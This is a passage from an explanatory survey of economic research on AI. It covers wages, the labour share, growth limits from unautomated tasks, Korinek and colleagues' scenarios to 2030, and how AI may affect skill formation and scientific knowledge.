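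While firms are deploying AI, output in the example rises by about 7% but wages stay flat, because the additional AI labour exactly offsets the effect of the additional equipment on wages. Wages rise again only when AI reaches a limit, such as a shortage of data or electricity, and further investment goes into equipment that people use. Owners finance the boom by consuming less, and they bear the losses when prices correct. Caballero concludes that even a failed boom leaves wages no lower than before, but this result depends on full employment, which a real crash might well end.

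### A smaller share of a larger output

Wages and the labour share move in opposite directions in Caballero's model. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that this is normal in rich countries. When the share falls by 1%, hourly pay still rises if output per hour grows by more than about 1%. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling labour and capital doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per hour worked. If the actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages.

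Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is too high in this sense in all twelve industrialised countries they examine. For the United States, a 1% fall in the share goes with a 2.4% rise in wages. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share, and nearly all of the rest to TFP growth and more capital per hour worked.

These magnitudes are much less secure than the theorem. In the simplest version of the equation behind them,

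output per hour = A × k^(1 − λ),

where A is TFP, *k* is capital per hour worked and λ is the labour share. Lowering λ raises output only if *k* is greater than 1. Measured in dollars, *k* is in the hundreds. Measured in thousands of dollars it is below 1, and the same formula would make a falling labour share reduce output. The equation in effect assumes that a dollar of equipment does as much in a newly automated task as an hour of work, and the data on output and labour shares cannot confirm that. Autor and Kausik themselves warn that a labour share that falls because firms gain market power would lower wages.

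Other models give a firmer condition, based on the elasticity of substitution between AI and people, which measures how strongly firms shift from one to the other when their relative cost changes. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital raises wages while lowering the labour share as long as this elasticity lies between 1 and 1/α, where α is the share of output that goes to conventional capital. If α is one third, the upper limit is 3. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) implies the same upper limit. Existing estimates fall below it, but they describe past technology, and AI that could take over whole jobs might be a much closer substitute for people.

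### Whether high saving helps

The owners in Caballero's model closely resemble those in Fornaro and Wolf's, and in both models their saving eventually lowers the interest rate. In Caballero's model the low rate makes a large capital stock affordable, while in Fornaro and Wolf's it brings the economy closer to the lower bound on interest rates. Caballero's model has a single rate of return and no such bound. If safe bonds paid three percentage points less than capital, a smaller gap than the five points Fornaro and Wolf assume, the bond rate in his example would be about zero in the low-capital state and −0.4% in the high-capital one. The saving that makes the economy richer could then also push it into a slump, unless inflation or government spending offset the effect.

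Caballero cites a finding by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that yields on long-term US government bonds fall around major AI model releases. He reads this as a sign that investors expect lower rates in a high-capital future, but lower rates are equally consistent with the trap that Fornaro and Wolf describe.

Edhan and Hellman ask when automation can finance itself without workers' savings, a point they call breakaway. Suppose owners receive 40 of an output of 100 and save 40% of it, or 16, while maintaining and extending the automated system costs 20 a year. Workers' savings must supply the other 4, so automation that cuts wages too quickly undermines its own funding. If owners' income reaches 50, they save 20 and no longer need workers' savings. After breakaway, pay can rise or fall depending on how easily AI replaces people.

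Obsolescence slows capital accumulation because firms must replace outdated equipment before their capital can grow. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy with unequal households. Saving, capital and total consumption all rise in a case that combines large productivity gains, strong benefits for skilled workers and little obsolescence.

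Sharing owners' income with workers increases the capital stock in some of these models and reduces it in others. In the robot example, a transfer to workers builds capital, because the young workers save part of it and the old owners would have saved nothing. In Berg and colleagues' model and in Caballero's, workers spend whatever they receive, so a cash transfer raises their living standards at once but slows the investment that would later raise wages. A public fund of the kind Imas proposes would avoid part of this slowdown, because the shares stay invested and households spend only the dividends. Investment would still fall to the extent that private owners would have reinvested those dividends. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in such a fund.

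## Growth models in which unautomated work limits the gains

An economy can fall into stagnation (2), in which essential work that AI has not sped up limits total output, even if spending holds up and savings pay for new equipment. Economists have estimated how severe this stagnation might be with methods ranging from a one-line calculation to simulations of the next two centuries.

### Cost shares and cost savings

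The one-line calculation rests on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one kind of work becomes cheaper, TFP in the whole economy rises by roughly

share of total costs × fall in cost.

If work that makes up 10% of costs becomes 30% cheaper, TFP rises by about 3%. The theorem applies to any efficient economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output, so economists can use it without knowing how the different kinds of work fit together. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, split the calculation into quantities that researchers can measure:

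The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the labour share multiplied by the share of people's work that AI can affect, the fraction of that work done with AI, and the saving each time AI is used.

If the labour share is 0.6, AI can affect 30% of work, people use it 40% of the time and it saves 0.45 in logarithms (about 36% of the cost), the gain is approximately 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. The exact gain in the model is 2.9%.

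The approximation gets worse as the savings grow, because the cost share changes. In the first section's example, where AI does a fifth of the work ten times faster, the automated work then takes only 2 of 82 hours. A second tenfold improvement would save less than 2 hours, compared with 18 for the first.

William Baumol described this general pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in his time. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity rises, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Over time, the sectors that improve slowly take up a larger share of spending, and their slow growth increasingly determines how fast the whole economy grows.

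Suppose an economy needs machine work and human work in fixed proportions, and each initially accounts for half of its costs. The cost of machine work halves every ten years, while the cost of human work never changes. Machine work's share of costs then falls from 50% to 33% after ten years, 20% after twenty and 11% after thirty. Productivity growth falls with it, from 3.5% a year to 2.3%, 1.4% and 0.8%, even though the machines keep improving at the same rate.

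### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. Usually firms can use somewhat more of whatever becomes cheap, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how much more. If σ is 0.5 and one kind of work becomes 10% cheaper, firms use only about 5% more of it, so its share of costs falls. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*., build their model on a standard production function of this type. With two groups of tasks it is

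output = [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each group that get done and α₁ and α₂ are their weights. When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

output = 1 ÷ (α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂).

If AI makes Y₁ infinite, the first term in the brackets disappears but the second does not, so output stays finite. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks weak links. The first term's share of the sum equals the automated tasks' share of costs, *s*, so removing it multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). More generally, for any σ below 1, the multiple is (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this to software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP; to all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third; and to a hypothetical share of 40%.

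| Rise in output if AI does the work without limit | 2% of costs | One third of costs | 40% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 24% |
| σ = 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 67% |
| σ = 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 363% |
| σ = 0.5, and displaced workers and equipment move to other tasks | 4% | 125% | 178% |

Better AI adds little to output beyond a certain point. When σ is 0.5, AI that does all cognitive work ten times better raises output by 43%, while infinitely good AI raises it by only 50%.

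Jones and Tonetti's formula keeps the output of every other task at its old level, so the people whose work AI has taken over contribute nothing new. The last row of the table assumes instead that they and their equipment move to the remaining tasks and are equally productive there, which makes the gains more than twice as large. An accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the first rows are closer to the short run.

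The results depend heavily on σ. At 1 or above, no task is essential, and unlimited output of even one task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. They argue that σ is no higher than estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They also argue that the falling share of income paid for computers since 2000 suggests a low value. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that some occupation-based estimates exceed 1.

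Weak links also exist within a single job. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Two well-known forecasts from 2024 used Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI would add to annual TFP growth over the following decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated less than 0.1 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7 points.

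Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of work, that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that within ten years, and that automation would cut the labour cost of each of those tasks by 27%. AI would therefore do about 4.6% of all work. Because labour makes up a little over half of costs, TFP would rise by about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel argued that AI could affect more work than Acemoglu assumed, and that falling computing costs would make it profitable to automate much more of it.

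Both forecasts relied on studies of earlier AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Most of these tasks involve software, but the trend suggests that any estimate from 2023 or 2024 of what AI can do is too low.

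Korinek and colleagues provide starting values for mid-2026 that can be compared with Acemoglu's. They estimate that AI affects 14% of work, based on the tasks for which people already use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. This is conservative because they count assistance at half weight and ignore tasks where use is rare. They assume that people do about 10% of that work with AI. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks. They also assume a saving of 26% to 36% each time AI is used, which is close to or somewhat above Acemoglu's figure.

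Multiplying these numbers implies that AI does about 1.4% of all work and has raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.4% since 2024, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. That 1.4% is nearly a third of Acemoglu's 4.6%, reached in about a quarter of his forecast period, and adoption is still accelerating, so his forecast will probably prove too low. Aghion and Bunel's forecast requires a TFP gain of about 7% by 2034. At the upper end of the savings above, AI would have to do about a quarter of all work to produce that gain. This is possible, but adoption would have to rise almost twentyfold.

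### From slowly improving people to fast improving machines

Hulten's theorem values a given set of improvements, but it does not explain how automation proceeds from one task to the next or why growth has been so steady meanwhile. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, treats AI as the latest stage in a long process of automating one task after another. It concludes that tasks not yet automated might hold back growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In a later model by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu, the machines themselves also improve. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while better machines lower it because their work becomes cheap. If the two effects balance, growth stays steady even as automation continues. This fits the American record of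 about 2% annual growth in income per person for 150 years.

Jones and Tonetti use a similar model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. At the moment of switching the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve quickly while people barely improve at all. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate without a computer is much better at writing essays today than in 1950. Their central equation is

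TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate).

Baseline growth is what would remain if machines improved no faster than people. TFP in American private business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was −0.1% a year, capital's share was 35%, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2. Almost all of the growth therefore came from machines improving faster than people.

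To get these figures, they start from the part of productivity growth that has the same effect as adding workers, which ran at 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, so people could concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this concentration adds 1.43 × 1.7, or 2.4% a year. That is slightly more than 2.3%, so none of the growth is left to attribute to people getting better at their work.

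The calculation assumes that firms first automate the tasks that take the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as arithmetic, tend to be easy for machines. If firms instead automated tasks that took little labour, people's own improvement would have contributed more than estimated.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The machines' work would have become ever cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements in the machines would have mattered less and less, as in Baumol's account. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared. They also modelled four industries with automation frozen in 1987. Motor vehicles would have lost 57% of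 their TFP growth, and retail and software 50% each. Computers would have lost only 20%, because everything in that industry was improving so quickly that less depended on new automation.

### Asking a chatbot how much is automated

The exercise uses standard economic statistics, but no agency records what fraction of tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to work it out from the literature on each industry and instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list the essential tasks in each sector and then to estimate how far machines performed each task in different years. By its estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

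The next table gives their results for private business under other assumptions. Growth rates are in per cent a year. Baseline growth is an upper bound, and the other two rows are lower bounds.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, with half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over people | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

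The last column is the most worrying because, if the chatbot overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points and the data would no longer show that automation drove growth. In a disclaimer in a January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the chatbot estimate the key "weak link" in their results. Freezing automation eliminated essentially all TFP growth in that version, so the estimate has already changed once.

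Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times. That would measure consistency, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time. Comparing its answers with those of historians for one or two industries would be a better test of accuracy. The list also excludes tasks that people did not do in 1950, such as repairing computers, because the model has a fixed set of tasks and treats new ways of working as better methods for old ones.

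### Slow acceleration or an explosion

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model and simulate the future. Better machines raise output, part of the output pays for research, and research produces better machines, which take over more tasks. They run the simulation with two speeds of improvement.

In the slower scenario, machines' productivity continues to grow 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it did in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. In the faster scenario, the gap is 9.5 points a year everywhere, as it was in the computer industry. Growth begins at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

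If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. This is the clearest case of stagnation (2), although the economy would by then be far richer than today's. In the slower simulation, the path with permanent human tasks and the path with full automation look almost identical for 75 years, so economists could not tell from the next few decades of growth figures which path the economy was on.

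The explosion occurs because machines can make more machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of output and that equipment loses 5% of its value each year. Suppose machines do everything and each dollar of them produces 40 cents of output a year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines become twice as productive, the stock grows by 11% a year, and after another doubling, by 27%. Growth keeps accelerating because no slow human task holds it back. The model reaches infinite income only because it leaves out limits such as land and energy.

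Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback through research. Jones and Tonetti measure this by how much output per person rises when total output, and with it the research budget, rises by 1%. If the answer is below 1%, growth settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1%, growth accelerates without limit. Their approximate formula is

feedback ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%,

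where 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, 3% is total growth at the start, and the automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The dividing line is an automation rate of 1.75%. The chatbot's estimate for private business is 1.7%, almost exactly on the line, and the rate they use for the computer industry, 4%, is far above it. If the true rate in private business were half the estimate, the feedback would be only 0.57, and with population growth of 1% a year, long-run growth in income per person would be about 1.3% instead of accelerating. The same uncertain number that underlies the historical result therefore also decides whether this model predicts slowing growth or a gradual acceleration.

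Despite the slow growth in the simulation, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" in his essay's abstract that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes the essay as a strong case for small effects in the medium term.

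### Critics who expect faster automation

Some critics accept the logic of weak links but expect far fewer of them to survive. The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the rerun of the fast simulation that Jones presented in May 2026. Its forecast depends mainly on robots matching a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work may need people for decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that the weak links will then be things like energy supply.

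If the historical pattern continues, with people still doing 19% of tasks and machines taking over 1.7% of the remainder each year, people will still do about 10% of tasks forty years from now. Bayesian Investor objects that this extrapolates from machines built for single purposes, whereas current AI systems transfer what they learn from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 or earlier, so they cannot settle this. The progress that METR measures supports the critics for work done on a computer, but it is weaker evidence about physical work, where progress has sometimes been slow. Jones points out that more than twenty years have passed since self-driving cars competed in a race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005.

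In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's simulations use a single stock of ideas to improve machines at every task at once. Coey argues that companies would instead aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits would be. Jones says that weak links are the source of scarcity and therefore earn high returns, which strengthens Coey's point. Coey also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, because it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas.

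Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies build computers to run them. This would probably change less than it seems to, because in Jones and Tonetti's model AI already counts as capital, which firms can accumulate without limit. The tasks that capital cannot yet do hold back growth, and digital workers would help only if they could do them.

### Three scenarios to 2030

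Jones also co-wrote Korinek and colleagues' paper, which the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published in September 2026. The paper has a much shorter horizon than his work with Tonetti and assumes the speed of AI progress instead of estimating it from history. That is why growth is above 15% by 2030 in one of its scenarios, while it is 2.5% by 2075 in the slow simulation. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

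They divide workers into two groups. The first, 62% of workers, has cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs. The second has all other occupations, such as building, cleaning and driving. AI affects only the first group. People who lose cognitive jobs can look for work in the other group, but changing occupation takes time. The table gives the main assumptions and then the results for the start of 2030.

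| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
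| Labour share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, Hulten's formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.8, or about 14%, and the exact figure is 13.4%. GDP rises much more because firms also invest heavily, and the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. The 15% growth rate occurs while AI is spreading. It would not necessarily last, since the model stops in 2030 and robots do not take over physical work.

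In this scenario, GDP is about a third higher than it would be without AI, but the labour share is about a quarter lower, so total labour income is only 0.5% higher. Capital income is 81% higher. Workers in other occupations gain about as much as cognitive workers lose, because physical work is now the scarce weak link. This is stagnation (3) for workers as a group, and a sharp loss for many office workers and professionals. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

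How the losses are distributed depends on how quickly pay adjusts and how easily the economy can add capital. If cognitive pay could fall freely, it would drop by 42% and 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, it would end up 2.8% above its path without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If capital were scarce, its owners would capture more of the gains, and the average wage would fall by 9% instead of rising by about 10%. If capital were available without limit at the old rate of return, the average wage would rise by 30%.

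The worst outcome for workers can occur without the most powerful AI. Korinek and colleagues also combine the substantial scenario's AI with scarce capital, no new tasks and the extreme scenario's degree of automation. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but labour income is lower by 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gains.

None of these scenarios includes stagnation (1). Korinek and colleagues say they leave out any feedback from lost wages to spending. The omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where capital's share of income rises by 15 percentage points. In Fornaro and Wolf's benchmark with a fixed interest rate, a shift of that size would cut output by about 27%. Investment in the 56% larger capital stock would support spending while firms were building it, but the risk of stagnation would grow once they had finished.

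Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they entered each person's answers into the model, the median result was that GDP in 2030 would be 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understates what is already visible in the data.

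More than one reviewer also argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Even in its extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because research spending rises only in line with GDP, new ideas become harder to find, and the benefits of extra research take decades to build up.

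## Whether automation could slow the production of new knowledge

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, AI speeds up research a little. Some economists worry that it could instead slow research, raising output per worker today while people produce fewer new ideas or learn fewer of the skills needed to produce them. This is stagnation (4). Ideas matter for long-run growth because any number of people can use the same one at once. A firm that hires more workers has to buy more laptops, but all its workers can use the same spreadsheet design. Giving each worker more laptops soon stops helping, so over a century output per person keeps rising only if people keep finding better ways to use their equipment.

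### Why steady growth needs ever more research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts an idea as an advance that raises productivity by a given percentage, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady growth. For the whole American economy, it measures growth by total factor productivity (TFP) and estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research, software and similar products by the pay of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s this number rose 23-fold, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity, or growth per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

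Computer chips show the same pattern within one industry. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. The industry kept up this pace for nearly half a century, but by the end it needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields also fell, by about 5% a year.

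A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling added vastly more transistors than the first and, unsurprisingly, took more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. For living standards, however, percentage growth is the relevant measure. If research productivity falls 5% a year, it halves every 13 or 14 years, and research effort has to double in that time to keep growth steady. AI might supply the extra effort, but it could also weaken the human part of it.

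### When machines do the juniors' work

Many experts learned their trade by doing routine work for somebody better at it. A junior lawyer who checks contracts for a partner also sees how the partner spots problems. Economists call such skill tacit knowledge, and people acquire it by practice and observation because nobody can fully write it down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when machines take over the routine work.

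People in the model are novices for the first half of their careers and experts for the second. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and pick up that expert's skill, unless they come up with a better idea of their own. They pay for this training by accepting low wages. But they have no savings, and a wage cannot fall below zero, so they cannot pay the best experts the full value of the training. Those experts therefore hire too few novices and use too many machines.

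To estimate the cost, Ide (2025) assumes that each career stage lasts 20 years and that 65% of the economy's 2% annual growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. He pairs two rates of automation with the forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel.

| | 5% of entry-level tasks automated | 30% of entry-level tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| One-off productivity gain | 0.71% | 7% |
| Loss of annual growth, in percentage points | 0.05 | 0.35 |
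| Time until the loss cancels the gain | under 15 years | 20 years |
| Output in 2100, compared with no AI | −2.7% | −14.2% |

Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, not a forecast. They leave out any help AI gives to innovation, and they depend heavily on the assumption that passing on tacit knowledge accounts for 65% of growth. If it accounted for a third, his formula would give a loss of about 0.09 points in the second column instead of 0.35. If firms created new junior roles after twenty years, growth would recover, but the economy would have lost enough tacit knowledge to erase the one-off gain.

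In a later version of the paper, growth can slow even if every novice still has a job. The best experts hire fewer novices, so more novices work for less skilled experts and learn less. With the parameter values behind one of Ide's charts, automation raises output by 68% at once, but growth per career stage drops from 30% to 10%. After three stages, output is back to where it would have been without automation, and from then on it is lower. Ide cites Oyer's study of economists as evidence that a first employer matters this much. Economists who graduated into a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards.

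But in the later version, if machines save experts enough supervision time, the best experts can run more projects and may train more novices than before. Ide thinks early studies of junior employment point to displacement instead, but none of them tracks where the displaced juniors went.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues compared natural-science papers that used AI with papers that did not. The AI teams had 1.99 junior scientists on average, against 2.89 in the others. But the juniors who used AI were about 14% more likely to go on to lead projects, and they did so 1.37 years sooner. Fewer people may be receiving training in these fields, although those who do seem to advance faster.

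Frey (2026) points out in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that firms need experts even to use AI safely. In spring 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing citations that an AI tool had invented, and opposing counsel caught the errors before the firm did. A firm that trains fewer juniors will later have fewer people who can notice such mistakes.

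### Whether people learn less with AI

People who keep their jobs might still learn less if AI does the difficult parts. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They all knew the programming language Python but not Trio, an add-on for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks in Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

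The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI system's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Twelve who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while another twelve who asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written averaged 65% or more. But the engineers chose these approaches themselves, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more curious or more able. The trial was also small, and the quiz came minutes after the tasks.

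Other experiments found conflicting average effects. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised students' scores by about one standard deviation. Access to AI during the session added roughly a quarter of that on a test taken without AI, and a smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several trials, including a set by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants. In Liu's trials, AI improved people's immediate performance but left them worse at working alone afterwards, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

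The trials suggest that AI can teach people who want to learn and can also let them skip the effort of learning. The second use is probably more common in jobs with deadlines. But no trial has yet followed people for the years it takes to become an expert, and a skill may not be worth keeping if AI can do the task reliably. Losing skills would affect growth mainly in work where people still have to judge AI's output or go beyond it.

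### Crowding into questions with plenty of data

Scientists could keep all their skills and still produce less new knowledge if they used AI to study the same topics. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and found 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

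To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a language model to represent each paper as a point in space, with papers on similar topics close together, and then measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller area than samples of other papers, and AI use was associated with scientists engaging 22% less with one another's work. A topic's popularity and funding explained little of this, but data availability explained a good deal, since AI needs data to learn from.

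The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, though their share was growing fast. Most used older machine-learning methods, and Hao and colleagues call their results for generative AI preliminary. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel work and more citations, especially when researchers adapt AI to their own field.

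The release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, is a cleaner test because researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions in July 2021. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) finds that basic research on proteins without a known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Here AI supplied missing data and drew researchers towards neglected questions. Whether AI narrows science may therefore depend on whether it mostly uses existing data or creates data where there was little.

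### When shared knowledge runs down

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how a community could lose general knowledge even though everybody makes better decisions. A person who wants to invest savings needs general knowledge, such as how bonds differ from shares, and knowledge of their own situation, such as when they will need the money. People usually learn both at once, and some of the general knowledge reaches others. If an AI agent simply recommends a portfolio, the investor has less reason to study, so less general knowledge reaches others.

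The loss can compound because general knowledge makes a person's own learning more useful, so people may learn less as it shrinks. Suppose, in an example simpler than the paper's model, that a tenth of general knowledge goes out of date every year and people's learning exactly replaces it. AI advice then cuts learning by a fifth. If nothing else changed, the stock of knowledge would settle at 80% of its old level. If each 1% fall in knowledge also made people learn 0.5% less, it would settle at 64%. If each 1% fall made them learn 1% less, it would keep shrinking towards zero.

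Acemoglu and colleagues call this last outcome "knowledge collapse". In their model it occurs when people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives and AI advice is accurate enough. More accurate advice makes people better off up to a point, beyond which the lost knowledge outweighs the gain. The researchers suggest deliberately making AI advice less precise, or improving how people pool what they learn, which has no such trade-off. If AI systems can generate knowledge themselves, but not well enough to replace people entirely, some knowledge survives the collapse.

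*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) accepts the logic of this argument but doubts its conclusion. It cites, as partial support for the argument, a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. But the result depends on how strongly people's effort responds, which nobody has measured, and people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. The paper also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, which is hard to defend as of late 2026.

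### Automating old work or opening up new work

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey has a broader reason to doubt that AI will raise long-run growth. He distinguishes automating existing work from inventions that make new things possible. In a 2025 talk reported by DLD News, he contrasted the automatic elevator, which replaced its operators and did little else, with the telescope, which opened up new fields of science. He told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that if people had only automated since 1800, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, antibiotics or computers. Automation alone eventually runs into diminishing returns, much as Baumol described.

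Frey also thinks that academic careers push scientists to use AI in the wrong way. Because they have to publish constantly, they use its speed to run more projects instead of pursuing one more deeply, according to the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026). He doubts that language models will make breakthroughs themselves. In his 2025 talk, he imagined a language model in 1900 predicting that people would never fly, on the grounds that no bird heavier than 30 pounds could.

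### What AI discovered in 2026

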